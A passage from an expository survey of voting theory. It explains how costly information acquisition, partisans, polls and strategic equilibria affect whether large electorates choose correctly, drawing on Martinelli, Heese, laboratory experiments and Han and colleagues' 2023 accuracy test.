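In equilibrium all moderates buy the same x and follow their signals. Partisans of A and B cancel on average, so the average edge is (1 − 2ε)x, and the tie formula turns the condition into

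√(2/(πn)) × exp(−2n(1 − 2ε)²x²) × r ≈ C′(x)

As x rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so the two are equal at only one value of x. (Without partisans there are also equilibria in which everyone votes for the same option and nobody learns anything.) As n grows, the left side tends to zero for every x, so the solution x must also tend to zero, as Downs predicted for individual voters.

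### Why the first bit of information matters most

Since x becomes tiny, only the cost of tiny amounts of information matters in a large electorate. Let k be the standardised excess, which here is 2√n(1 − 2ε)x, and let φ(k) = exp(−k²/2)/√(2π) be the height of the normal curve at k. The probability of a tie is then about 2φ(k)/√n. Putting this into the equilibrium condition and rearranging gives

k/φ(k) = 4r(1 − 2ε) ÷ (C′(x)/x)

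The left side rises from zero to infinity as k does. The majority's accuracy, Φ(k), therefore depends on what happens to C′(x)/x as x shrinks. If C′(0) = 0, this ratio tends to C″(0), the rate at which marginal cost starts to rise. Martinelli's theorem follows:

- If C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero, √n·x grows without limit and accuracy tends to 1.
- If C′(0) = 0 and C″(0) is a positive, finite number c, accuracy tends to Φ(k), where k solves k/φ(k) = 4(r/c)(1 − 2ε).
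- If C′(0) is positive or C″(0) is infinite, accuracy tends to one half.

If C′(0) is positive, even the first small amount of information costs something, and voters stop buying it entirely once the electorate is large enough. For example, if r = 1 and C′(0) = 0.01, nobody buys information once there are more than about 6,400 voters, because the probability of a tie is then below 0.01 even in an evenly divided electorate.

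Martinelli works through examples with the cost functions x³ and x², r = 1 and no partisans, for 101 and 1,001 voters. The table's results for larger electorates follow from the same condition.

| Voters | Competence, cost x³ | Error of the majority | Competence, cost x² | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.582 | 0.047 | 0.532 | 0.258 |
| 1,001 | 0.532 | 0.020 | 0.510 | 0.258 |
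| 10,001 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.503 | 0.259 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.5015 | 0.001 | 0.5003 | 0.259 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.259 |

If the cost of an edge x over a coin flip is x², voters choose an edge of order 1/√n, which is the critical scale, and a million voters are no more likely to decide correctly than a hundred. If the cost is x³, a million voters each have a competence of 0.5015, and the majority is wrong in about one vote in a thousand. If the cost is x^1.5, for which C″(0) is infinite, the majority is wrong with probability 0.478 with 101 voters and 0.498 with 10,001.

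A crowd is no more accurate than an individual here. A person deciding alone is always pivotal and would buy perfect information whether the cost is x³ or x². Adding two more voters lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.91 with the cost x³ and to 0.79 with the cost x². As more voters are added, accuracy climbs back towards 1 with x³ but keeps falling with x², down to 0.741.

Higher stakes help in the second case. The probability that a normal quantity falls more than k standard deviations below its mean is less than φ(k)/k, so the limiting error is less than

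c ÷ (4r(1 − 2ε))

For the cost x², c is 2. The limiting error falls from 0.259 at r = 1 to 0.041 at r = 10 and about 0.0045 at r = 100. Partisans make the error larger because fewer people learn anything.

Voters in this second case also spend far too little by their own standards. With 10,000 voters, a cost of x² and r = 1, each spends about 0.00001 and the majority is right 74 percent of the time. If each spent 0.0004 instead, the majority would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time, and everyone would be better off. Voters don't spend that much because each bears the whole cost of spending more but gets only one ten-thousandth of the total benefit.

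### How fast the error falls

Martinelli proves that √n·x grows without limit when C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero, but does not say how fast. For costs of the form x^γ with γ above 2, a rough derivation from the equilibrium condition, ignoring constants, gives the rate.

For such costs, C′(x)/x = γx^(γ−2). Since x is proportional to k/√n, and k turns out to grow very slowly, this ratio shrinks roughly like n^(−(γ−2)/2). So k/φ(k) must grow roughly like n^((γ−2)/2). The main part of k/φ(k) is exp(k²/2), and taking logarithms gives k²/2 ≈ ((γ − 2)/2) ln n, or

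k ≈ √((γ − 2) ln n)

So √n·x grows without limit, but only like √(ln n). For large k the majority's error is close to φ(k)/k and therefore falls like n^(−(γ−2)/2), up to logarithmic factors.

With the cost x³, the error probability is about 1/√n, so a hundred times as many voters should make errors about ten times as rare. Going from 10,001 voters to 1,000,001 actually makes them 7.5 times as rare, because of the logarithmic factor. With a fixed edge, error falls exponentially. Even where the jury theorem's conclusion still holds, error therefore falls far more slowly when voters must pay for information.

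### Why these elections stay close

k grows slowly because if the right option were many standard deviations ahead, ties would be so rare that nobody would pay for information, and the lead would shrink. Martinelli proves that when C′(0) = 0, the probability that the lead exceeds any fixed percentage tends to zero. With the cost x³, the right option's expected lead is 16 percentage points among 101 voters, 6 points among 1,001 and 0.3 points among a million.

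Elections in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 model are close because hardly anyone's vote depends on their signal. When voters must pay for information, every moderate follows a signal, but elections are still close because the signals are barely more accurate than a coin flip.

Data from Gelman and colleagues showed that real leads shrink much more slowly than this. One possible reason is that people pick up some political information without trying. Martinelli points out that if a small amount of information is free, every moderate has at least a fixed edge, and the majority becomes reliable whether or not anyone acquires more.

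Shared swings in opinion could also produce large leads, but they undermine the theorem. Suppose the balance between the two groups of partisans shifts by a few percentage points between elections, equally often in either direction and regardless of which option is right. Voters who have to pay for all their information still have edges close to zero, and an edge of a tenth of a point can't overcome a swing of three points. The swing then decides almost every large election, and accuracy tends to one half even with the cost x³. Martinelli's model avoids this because each voter's partisanship is independent of everyone else's.

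### Which costs are realistic?

Martinelli argues that if C is just the cost of "paying a little attention", it is reasonable to assume that C′(0) = 0 and that C″(0) is finite. These conditions guarantee an accuracy above one half, but an accuracy of 1 also requires C″(0) = 0.

A standard measure of information in economics, the expected reduction in entropy (uncertainty), gives a positive C″(0). Many models set the cost of a signal at λ times this reduction, where λ is the price of a unit of information. If the two options are equally likely to be right, a weak signal reduces entropy by about 2x², so its cost is close to 2λx² and c is 4λ. With r = 1 and no partisans, Martinelli's formula becomes k/φ(k) = 1/λ. *Elections with Opinion Polls* (Gomberg and Hoshino, 2025) derives the same limit directly from entropy costs. At λ = 0.5 the majority's accuracy tends to 0.741, as it did with the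 cost x².

Gomberg and Hoshino then let voters learn from polls how everyone else is going to vote. Voters can now save their attention for close races, where it might make a difference. When the two options are equally likely to be right, any vote count that elects the right option is e^(1/λ) times as likely as the mirror-image count that elects the wrong one, where e is 2.718. The probability of a correct majority is therefore

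e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ))

At λ = 0.5, the majority is correct with probability 0.88, for any number of voters. Gomberg and Hoshino prove that the formula also holds for unequal prior probabilities, as long as the prior odds are less lopsided than e^(1/λ) to 1. Elections still become closer as the electorate grows, but the polls make votes depend on one another, so the normal formula no longer connects the size of the lead to accuracy. The result also assumes that the polls exactly match the final vote once voters have finished responding to them.

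Differences in skill make the majority less accurate. Triossi (2009), in *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?*, assumes that some people have more difficulty processing political information than others, and finds that accuracy can fall to one half. Suppose that voters' marginal cost is α + x, where α measures their lack of skill and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only voters whose α is below r times the probability of a tie acquire any information. They make up a fraction of order 1/√n of the electorate, and the x they acquire is also of order 1/√n, so the average edge is of order 1/n, well below the critical scale.

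Triossi finds that information must become cheaper in two ways to prevent this, and a more general example shows why. If marginal cost is α^a + x^b, the fraction of voters who buy information is at most of order n^(−1/(2a)), and the amount each of them buys is at most of order n^(−1/(2b)). The average edge can reach the critical scale only if 1/a + 1/b ≤ 1, so both a and b must be above 1. Making small amounts of information very cheap for the most skilled voters isn't enough if those amounts are expensive for nearly everyone else.

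Like Paroush, Triossi considers letting only the most competent people vote, and shows that a well-chosen cut-off raises accuracy above one half. Better education has the same effect in the model, and Triossi prefers to interpret the result in terms of education.

### A second equilibrium

Martinelli also considers an electorate in which one option has more partisans than the other. Suppose that 30 percent of voters are partisans of A, 10 percent are partisans of B and 60 percent are moderates. In a large electorate, about a third of the moderates vote for B without learning anything, which cancels A's advantage. The other moderates, who make up 40 percent of the electorate, buy information and follow their signals.

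Voters' initial leanings are a more troublesome imbalance. In Martinelli's main model, moderates who know nothing are exactly indifferent between the options, but real voters usually lean one way before they learn anything. Heese (2022) found in *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information* that this lean creates a second equilibrium. The full proof is in Heese's *On Political Information and Culture*.

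Heese leaves out partisans, so all voters want the right option. Before learning anything, they would rather have A, because A is more likely to be right or because more is at stake when it is. In a large electorate, every equilibrium in which anyone buys information has the same form. Each voter votes for A without learning anything with probability δ, and otherwise buys a signal and follows it. A's expected share is

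1/2 + δ/2 + (1 − δ)x when A is right

1/2 + δ/2 − (1 − δ)x when B is right

Voters must be equally willing to do either of these things. Since signals are very weak, this means that a tie has to cancel the voters' lean towards A. If A is three times as likely as B to be right and the stakes are equal, a tie must be about three times as likely when B is right. By the tie formula, the ratio is about exp(4nδx) when δ and x are small, so

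nδx ≈ ln(3)/4 ≈ 0.27

This can hold with a small δ and a larger x, or the other way round. If δ is below about 2x, B is ahead when B is right. If δ is above that, A is ahead whichever option is right. Voters must also buy information until its marginal cost equals the expected gain, and one solution of each kind meets this condition.

The table gives both solutions for 10,001 voters with a cost of x³, a stake of 1 and a probability of 3/4 that A is right. The numbers come from solving Heese's two equilibrium conditions.

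| | High-information equilibrium | Low-information equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who choose A without learning | 0.23% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy of the other voters' signals | 0.5118 | 0.5007 |
| A's expected share when A is right | 51.29% | 52.12% |
| A's expected share when B is right | 48.93% | 51.99% |
| Probability of a tie | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 690,000 |
| Probability that A wins when A is right | 0.995 | above 0.9999 |
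| Probability that B wins when B is right | 0.983 | 0.00003 |

In the low-information equilibrium, only about one voter in 25 votes for A without checking. These votes put A safely ahead in both states, so a tie is very unlikely and the other voters have almost no reason to acquire information. The little they do acquire moves A's expected share by only 0.13 percentage points, while chance moves the share by half a point, so the equilibrium is not informative in the sense of the previous section. The majority is right three times in four, as often as if everyone had voted for A.

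Heese proves that when the cost function C satisfies C′(0) = C″(0) = 0, every large enough electorate has two kinds of equilibrium. As the electorate grows, the probability that the right option wins tends to 1 in the first kind, while in the second, low-information kind, the probability that A wins tends to 1 in both states. These are the only possible limits if anyone buys information and the outcome probabilities converge. The low-information equilibrium exists even with a cost of exp(−1/x), which is smaller near zero than any power of x. Heese also finds both equilibria with only 21 voters and a cost of x^2.3.

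The low-information equilibrium disappears only if voters are exactly indifferent beforehand, which would be a coincidence. The published version of Martinelli's article includes a theorem for voters who are not indifferent. Heese notes that its wording could mean either that every equilibrium with some information leads to the right option or that at least one does. Only the second reading is true, so cheap information makes a reliable majority possible, but voters may still end up in the low-information equilibrium.

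### When learning encourages others to learn

Downs treated other voters' knowledge as a reason not to become informed. This is correct if only informed people vote. The more the others know, the further ahead the right option is in both states of the world, and the rarer ties become, so a single vote is less likely to decide the result.

When some people vote for A regardless, learning by other voters can instead increase each voter's incentive to learn. One of Heese's examples has 401 voters, equal stakes and a probability of 3/4 that A is right. If 20 percent of these voters choose A without learning and the others learn nothing either, A's expected share of the vote is 60 percent in both states, and the probability of a tie is about 0.00001. If the others' signals improve to an accuracy of 0.625, the expected vote is exactly even when B is right, and the overall probability of a tie rises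 to 0.01. Each voter then has almost nine hundred times as much to gain from information as before.

This is not true at every level of knowledge. The first small improvement in the others' signals mostly widens A's lead when A is right, which makes ties a little rarer. Beyond an accuracy of 0.625, B pulls ahead when B is right, and ties become rarer again. In between, better signals make ties more likely, which gives each voter more reason to learn. Two equilibria can therefore exist, one in which voters expect others to be informed and inform themselves because they expect a close race, and one in which they stay uninformed because they expect a safe win for A.

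The model does not determine which of these expectations people will have. Heese attributes the difference to political culture, noting that in some places people regard following the news as a civic duty, while others assume that important news will reach them anyway. Heese also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Dunning and colleagues, which found that standard campaigns to inform voters had little effect. The model could explain this result, because making information easier to get does not move voters out of the low-information equilibrium if they still expect others to stay ignorant. But the campaigns may have failed for simpler reasons, such as people ignoring them, and the meta-analysis did not test what voters expected of each other.

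### Buying information in the laboratory

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) tested whether people buy less information in larger groups. They put 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh in groups of 3, 7 or 13. A computer assigned each group a red or a blue jar, and the group had to identify its colour by majority vote. Before voting, members could pay to see one ball from the jar, which matched the jar's colour with probability 0.7 in some sessions and 1 in others. If the majority was right, every member got 100 points, worth a dollar. Nobody could abstain, and the groups changed at random over 25 rounds.

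A ball with accuracy 0.7 raises a voter's probability of voting correctly by 0.2, so its value is 20 points times the probability that the other members' votes tie. In a group of three whose other members both buy, that probability is 0.42 and the ball is worth 8.4 points. In a group of seven it is worth at most 6.25 points, which is its value when none of the others buys. At a price of 8 points, everyone in a group of three should buy and nobody in a group of seven should.

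| Accuracy of a ball | Group size | Members who bought: predicted | Observed | Correct majorities: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | 3 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 7 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When a ball revealed the colour for certain, people behaved much as the theory predicts. When it didn't, they bought too little information in groups of three and far too much in larger groups. The decline from 58 to 46 percent was not statistically significant, and larger groups were more accurate, as in Condorcet's original theorem. Bhattacharya and colleagues can explain the pattern by assuming that subjects dislike risk and sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake costs less. An unnecessary purchase cost the buyer only a few cents on average, so subjects had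 little incentive to avoid one.

In another experiment, voters instead bought less information than theory predicts. Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, tested committees of three and seven students in Mexico City. Each member earned 1,000 points if the committee decided correctly, and could buy a signal that was right two-thirds of the time at a random price between 1 and 100 points. Members could also abstain. Under majority rule, theory predicts that 56 percent of members in committees of three and 39 percent in committees of seven should buy a signal, but 33 percent did in both. Committees of three decided correctly 60 percent of the time and committees of seven 63 percent, compared with predictions of 67 and 71 percent.

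Members without a signal should have abstained and left the decision to those who had one, but 76 percent of them voted in the committees of three and 61 percent in the committees of seven. Elbittar and colleagues estimate that around 40 percent of the students treated a hunch as evidence, and so saw no need to buy a signal and no reason to abstain.

People bought too much information in one experiment and too little in the other, but in both, purchases of imperfect signals depended much less on group size than they should have. If that continued in large electorates, majorities would be more reliable than Martinelli's model predicts. A group of thirteen can't show whether it does, because the model's conclusions concern thousands or millions of voters, and a vote among thirteen people ends in a tie often enough for a signal to be worth several cents.

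There is also some evidence that people learn more when they expect others to. In Mechtenberg and Tyran's experiment (*Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice*, 2019), players could sign a petition to decide by vote instead of leaving the decision to an expert. When a petition succeeded, players became more optimistic that others would get informed, and they then bought more information themselves. The effect was larger than that of cutting the price of information from high to intermediate. This fits Heese's account, in which learning by some voters encourages others to learn, although the players may have been responding to a sense of shared commitment rather than to the chance of a tie.

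## 2023: a test of whether a voting strategy picks the correct outcome

Martinelli and Heese work out how people will vote in equilibrium and then which option wins. Han and colleagues presented a different approach at a computing conference in London in July 2023. They take any set of voting strategies, sensible or not, and test whether a large electorate using them would almost surely choose the correct outcome.

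### The model

In this model, n people vote on a proposal, such as a stricter pandemic policy. It passes if at least a fraction μ of them vote to accept. The state is H (high risk) or L (low risk), and everyone knows the prior probability of each. Given the state, each voter independently receives a high or a low signal. High signals are more common in H than in L, but they may outnumber low signals in both states, for instance after a week of rising case numbers.

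Some voters are partisans, who want either acceptance or rejection whatever the state. The rest, whom Han and colleagues call contingent, want acceptance in H and rejection in L. The proportions of the three groups stay fixed as the electorate grows, and neither group of partisans is large enough to decide the vote alone. The full-information outcome is therefore acceptance in H and rejection in L. This setting comes from Schoenebeck and Tao's *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*. They point out that people who vote by their private signals can miss an option that all of them would prefer if they knew the state.

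A strategy consists of two probabilities, that of voting to accept after a low signal and that of doing so after a high one. Once we know everyone's strategy, we can calculate the excess vote share in each state:

f_H = expected share voting to accept in H − μ

f_L = expected share voting to reject in L − (1 − μ)

The test uses the smaller of the two, called f. An electorate that chooses correctly only in H is right only as often as H occurs, so a strategy has to work in both states. Accuracy here means the probability of the full-information outcome averaged over the two states. (The paper's word for it is "fidelity".)

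### Three cases

The theorem concerns √n·f as n grows. This quantity may not converge, so the theorem uses its lower limit, the lowest value it keeps approaching.

- If √n·f tends to infinity, accuracy tends to 1.
- If the lower limit of √n·f is negative, accuracy does not tend to 1.
- If the lower limit is zero or a finite positive number, and the variance of the number of votes to accept is at least proportional to n, accuracy does not tend to 1.

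The 2023 condition has the same form as Berend and Paroush's 1998 condition, but it must hold in both states, and it applies to any threshold and even if all the voters change their strategies whenever the electorate grows.

Hoeffding's inequality proves the first two cases. The first works as it did for a positive edge, and Han and colleagues show that the probability of error is at most 2·exp(−2nf²). When f is negative, the same inequality bounds the probability of a correct outcome. If √n·f is −1/2 or lower for infinitely many n, then for those n, in the state with the smaller excess, the correct option's expected vote count is at least √n/2 below the number it needs to win. It therefore wins with probability at most exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. The normal approximation would give at most 0.16, but any bound below 1 is enough for the proof.

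For the third case, Hoeffding's inequality is no help. It shows that large deviations are rare, and the proof now has to show that a deviation big enough to produce the wrong outcome is reasonably common. The normal curve gives a probability for that, but only approximately, so the proof also needs a limit on the error of the approximation. The Berry-Esseen theorem supplies one. For a sum of independent quantities, the error is never more than

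0.56 × (sum of the third moments) ÷ (variance of the sum)^(3/2)

where the third moment of a vote is the average cube of its distance from its mean, ignoring the sign. If n voters are evenly divided, each third moment is 1/8 and the variance is n/4, so the limit is 0.56/√n. For a hundred tosses of a fair coin it is 0.056. The largest actual error is 0.040, since the chance of at most 50 heads is 0.540 and the normal curve puts only half its area below 50.

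Suppose √n·f is at most η for infinitely many n, and the variance of the count is at least ψn. For those n, the standardised excess in the worse state is at most η/√ψ. By the Berry-Esseen theorem, accuracy in that state is then at most Φ(η/√ψ) plus an error that shrinks to zero, so accuracy can't tend to 1.

In their introduction, Han and colleagues summarise the theorem more loosely, as requiring the excess to be strictly positive. This is correct if everyone uses the same strategy at every n, because f is then constant and √n·f tends to plus infinity if f is positive, stays at zero if f is zero, and tends to minus infinity if f is negative. But if the strategies change with n so that f shrinks like 1/n, the summary is wrong, because f is positive but √n·f tends to zero.

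### A vote that needs 60 percent

In the paper's main example, 20 percent of voters are partisans of acceptance, 30 percent are partisans of rejection and 50 percent are contingent. Acceptance needs 60 percent of the vote, and the prior probability of high risk is 0.4. In L, a voter gets a low signal with probability 0.8. In H, a voter gets a high signal with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.75 in another.

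Suppose the partisans vote for their own side and the contingent voters follow their signals. In L the excess is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is ample. In H it is

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.05 with the stronger signal

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.025 with the weaker signal

With the partisans' votes fixed, acceptance needs four-fifths of the contingent votes. If contingent voters follow a signal that is right three times in four, only about three-quarters of them vote to accept when acceptance is correct, which is too few. A larger electorate makes this failure more certain.

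The contingent voters can fix this by accepting more often. Suppose they accept with probability 0.96 after a high signal and 0.48 after a low one. With the weaker signal, a contingent voter in H accepts with probability 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.84, and f_H becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.84 − 0.6 = 0.02. In L the excess drops from 0.3 to 0.112, which is still well above zero.

Han and colleagues have a general recipe for such strategies. They start with contingent voters who ignore their signals and accept with whatever probability, here 0.8, puts the expected share exactly at the threshold. They then lower that probability after a low signal and raise it after a high one. Using 0.5 after a low signal and 0.9 after a high one keeps the expected share for acceptance at the 60 percent threshold in H but lowers it to 49 percent in L, where low signals are more common. Raising the probability after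 a high signal slightly more puts the share above the threshold in H while keeping it below in L. The recipe works whenever high signals are more common in H than in L, so some strategy with a positive excess in both states always exists.

The accuracy in H depends on the standard deviation of the vote share. Only the n/2 contingent votes vary, so the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.84 × 0.16/n), or about 0.26/√n, which is about half what it would be if every vote were a coin toss. At 500 voters it is 0.0116, the standardised excess is 1.73 and accuracy is about 0.96. At 2,000 voters the standardised excess is 3.45 and accuracy is about 0.9997. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker guarantee. Its upper bound on the probability of error is 1.34 at 500 voters, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1, and 0.40 at 2,000 voters.

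The table gives the probability of acceptance in H, calculated from the exact binomial sums. It includes a signal that is high with probability 0.8, for which the expected share equals the threshold.

| Contingent voters | Probability of a high signal in H | f | 20 voters | 500 voters | 2,000 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow signals | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 1 |
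| Follow signals | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Follow signals | 0.75 | −0.025 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Mix, as above | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.9997 | 1 |

The problem is small in a committee of 20. With the weaker signal, its overall accuracy is 0.81 if contingent voters follow their signals and 0.84 if they mix. With 500 voters, the figures are 0.62 and 0.98. As the number of voters grows, a group whose contingent voters follow their signals rejects the proposal almost every time, so its accuracy tends to 0.6, the prior probability of low risk, which is the same as rejecting the proposal without a vote.

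Contingent voters can do much better than the mixed strategy in the example. If they always accept after a high signal and accept 62 percent of the time after a low one, f more than doubles, to 0.052. With 500 voters, the probability of error is then below one in a thousand in either state.

The test extends to more than two states if f is the smallest excess across all of them. Han and colleagues describe an example with 20 voters and three levels of risk, where acceptance needs 12 votes and is correct only at the highest level. If ten voters always accept, five always reject and five use their signals, which run from 1 to 4, acceptance needs two votes from the five who use their signals.

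A voter receives a signal of 3 or 4 with probability 0.4 at medium risk and 0.7 at high risk, and a signal of 4 with probability 0.2 at medium risk and 0.4 at high risk. The expected vote is exactly at the threshold at medium risk if the five voters accept on a 3 or a 4, and at high risk if they accept only on a 4. In both cases f is zero, and a larger electorate with the same proportions would be right only half the time at that level of risk. If the voters always accept on a 4 and accept half the time on a 3, f is 0.025 and the larger electorate is reliable at every level of risk.

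### Following signals and voting sincerely

Let a be the share of voters who always accept and s the share who follow their signals, while the rest always reject. If no signal is conclusive, accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

a + s × P(high signal in H) > μ > a + s × P(high signal in L)

When everyone follows signals, a is 0 and s is 1, so the threshold must lie between the two signal probabilities. Han and colleagues state the condition in this form, and it matches the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer gave for juries.

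Voting by one's signal fails when signals lean too far one way. *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting* (Han 2026), a doctoral dissertation that restates the theorem, gives an example under simple majority in which every voter is contingent and a high signal has probability 0.9 in H and 0.7 in L. The signals carry information, but if voters follow them, acceptance gets an expected 70 percent of the vote in L, where it is the wrong choice. A large electorate will therefore almost always accept in either state.

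The condition for everyone does not apply to an electorate with partisans, who won't vote against their own side because of a signal. In the 60 percent example with the weaker signal, the threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.75, so the vote would succeed if all the voters followed their signals. It fails because only half of them do. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the expected share in H is 57.5 percent, which is below the threshold.

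Whether sincere voters follow their signals depends on their prior beliefs and on what is at stake. In another of Han and colleagues' examples, all voters are contingent, the states are equally likely and signals are right with probability 0.8. If a correct acceptance is worth as much as a correct rejection, sincere voters follow their signals and succeed at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

Now suppose a correct acceptance is worth five times as much as a correct rejection. A voter with a low signal thinks H has probability 0.2, so accepting is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 and rejecting only 0.8. Everyone therefore accepts regardless of their signal, and the group is always wrong in L, even though all of them would prefer rejection there and 80 percent hold a signal that points to it. Accepting is a sensible precaution for a voter deciding alone, but a vote that pooled their signals would remove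 almost all the uncertainty that justifies it.

A voter with a low signal is indifferent at exactly four times the value, so the result depends on how often such voters accept. Under simple majority, the group succeeds if they accept less than 37.5 percent of the time.

With the biased signals in Han's dissertation, sincere voting fails for almost any stakes. Starting from even odds, a high signal raises the probability of H to 9/16 and a low one reduces it to 1/4. If a correct acceptance is worth v times a correct rejection, sincere voters always reject when v is below 7/9, always accept when v is above 3, and follow their signals in between. None of these strategies reliably picks the correct outcome, so sincere voting could succeed only when v is exactly 7/9 or 3, where one of the signals leaves voters indifferent.

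Han also considers people who vote to accept with a probability equal to their belief in H, which is 9/16 after a high signal and 1/4 after a low one. The expected vote share for acceptance is then 53.1 percent in H and 46.9 percent in L, so this strategy passes the test, but it is fragile. Voters' beliefs average out to the prior, so the expected shares in the two states lie on either side of it, and they are only about six points apart. Han warns of failure when the prior is close to 1, but by this calculation the strategy already fails if the prior probability of H is below about 0.47 or above about 0.53.

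Two other strategies give 54 percent of votes to accept in H and 42 percent in L. Everyone can reject after a low signal and accept with probability 0.6 after a high one, or 40 percent of the voters can always reject while the others follow their signals. Han doubts that real voters could agree on either strategy. With the first, they might each pick a different probability, and with the second, nobody has a particular reason to be among the 40 percent. The first worry seems less serious, because only the average probability matters, and any average from 0.56 to 0.71 works.

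These two strategies have the same f of 0.04, but their accuracy differs. With 500 voters in H, the group is right with probability 0.97 if everyone randomises and 0.9999 if 40 percent always reject. The fixed votes add no random variation, so the same excess equals more standard deviations.

### When few votes vary at random

Berend and Paroush's general theorem covers electorates in which most votes are fixed. An excess far below 1/√n can be enough to make such an electorate reliable, even if it fails the 2023 test.

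Suppose a million people have already decided how to vote, half to accept and half to reject, and a simple majority decides. Another 101 people follow signals that are right with probability 0.8 in either state. On average, the correct option gets about 30 votes more than half, so f is 0.00003 and √n·f is 0.03. But the million fixed votes cancel, so the other 101 people decide the outcome, and their majority is wrong only about once in a hundred billion elections.

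With exactly 101 signal-followers, accuracy would stay slightly below 1 however many fixed votes we added. If the number of signal-followers instead grows like n^(1/4), accuracy tends to 1 although √n·f tends to zero. The theorem leaves this case open, because the lower limit is zero but the variance is not proportional to n. Han and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call it "very special and rare", since almost everyone has to vote without any randomness while the expected share is almost exactly at the threshold. A theoretical example with the same structure is Preusser's equilibrium, in which three people follow their signals and all the other votes cancel out.

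Their own method nearly closes the gap. A vote is never more than 1 away from its mean, so the cube of that distance is no larger than its square, and the third moments add up to no more than the variance. The Berry-Esseen error is then at most 0.56/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of votes to accept. This vanishes if σ grows without limit, at any rate whatever. For such electorates,

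accuracy tends to 1 if and only if the standardised excess tends to infinity in both states

so the yardstick is the actual standard deviation of the vote, as it was for Berend and Paroush, and 1/√n is a stand-in for it. Only electorates whose σ stays bounded along some sequence of sizes need separate treatment.

Still, a million fixed votes are unlikely in practice. If each of those people tossed a coin instead, the number of votes to accept would have a standard deviation of 500, the surplus of 30 would be only 0.06 standard deviations, and accuracy would fall to 0.52. If only one in a hundred of them did, accuracy would be 0.73. The fixed votes must also be almost perfectly balanced. If they split 500,050 to 499,950, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, the larger side wins in both states unless all 101 signal-followers vote against it.

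The theorem assumes independent votes, so the stand-in can also overstate accuracy when votes are correlated. In the 60 percent example, the mixed strategy has an excess of 0.02 in H. If every pair of contingent votes has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the vote share never falls below 0.018, however many people vote. The excess is then at most 1.1 standard deviations, and if the share is still roughly normal, accuracy in H levels off at about 0.86.

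## 2023 to 2025: whether passing the test makes a strategy an equilibrium

The 2023 test shows whether a large electorate would choose correctly if people voted in a given way, but not whether they would keep voting that way. Ordinary equilibrium, in which no voter gains by changing strategy alone, is a poor guide to this because a single vote almost never matters in a large electorate.

Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, point out that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be an equilibrium. Their examples use the same signal probabilities as the pandemic vote among eleven people. Everyone voting to accept is an equilibrium, even though the group is then always wrong in one of the two states. If everyone instead follows their signals, a large group is almost always right, but this is not an equilibrium.

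The gain from deviating shrinks quickly as the number of voters grows, though. In that group of eleven, one voter who always rejected raised accuracy by 0.04. The gain is 0.002 with 101 voters and less than one part in a hundred billion with 1,001. It seems odd to discard a reliable way of voting because of so small a gain while keeping one that fails half the time.

### An equilibrium that groups cannot upset

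Under Han and colleagues' definition, a set of strategies is an approximate strong equilibrium if no group of voters, of any size, can switch strategies while everyone else carries on as before so that at least one member gains more than ε and no member loses. Voters compare expected utilities before they receive their signals, so a group can agree on a plan but can't pool its evidence.

An exact equilibrium (ε = 0) may not exist. Han and colleagues prove this with an example that has m + 1 partisans of acceptance, m partisans of rejection and two contingent voters. The states are equally likely, signals are right with probability 0.8 and a simple majority decides. The table gives each voter's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 100, under three sets of strategies. Partisans vote for their own side unless the first column lists them as following a signal.

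| Who follows signals | Acceptance partisans | Contingent voters | Rejection partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contingent voters and one acceptance partisan | 50.40 | 85.12 | 50.40 |
| Both contingent voters | 66.14 | 75.20 | 34.46 |
| One contingent voter, while the other always rejects | 50.30 | 76.00 | 50.30 |

In the first row, the acceptance partisan who follows a signal would do better by always accepting, which leads to the second row. Acceptance now has a head start of one vote, so a contingent voter does better to cancel it by always rejecting. That leads to the third row, where a single signal decides the vote. An acceptance partisan and the two contingent voters can then all gain by agreeing to follow their signals, which leads back to the first row. Under any other set of strategies, some group also has a reason to change its votes.

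The gains in this cycle are the same for every m because the partisans' votes nearly cancel and only three voters matter. In the 2023 model, by contrast, the number of contingent voters grows with the electorate, and approximate strong equilibria with ever smaller ε always exist.

### Why accurate strategies are stable and inaccurate ones are not

The main theorem of Han and colleagues concerns strategies in which partisans vote for their own side. For these,

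accuracy tends to 1 if and only if the strategies are an approximate strong equilibrium with ε tending to 0

If accuracy does not tend to 1, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many electorate sizes, some group can gain more than ε.

The condition on partisans is necessary. In the vote that needs 60 percent, with the weaker signal, a large electorate would almost always be right if everyone, including partisans, followed their signals. But the 30 percent who are partisans of rejection want the proposal to fail in both states, and they can make it fail by switching together to rejecting every time. Acceptance in H then falls from 75 percent to 52.5 percent, below the 60 percent needed.

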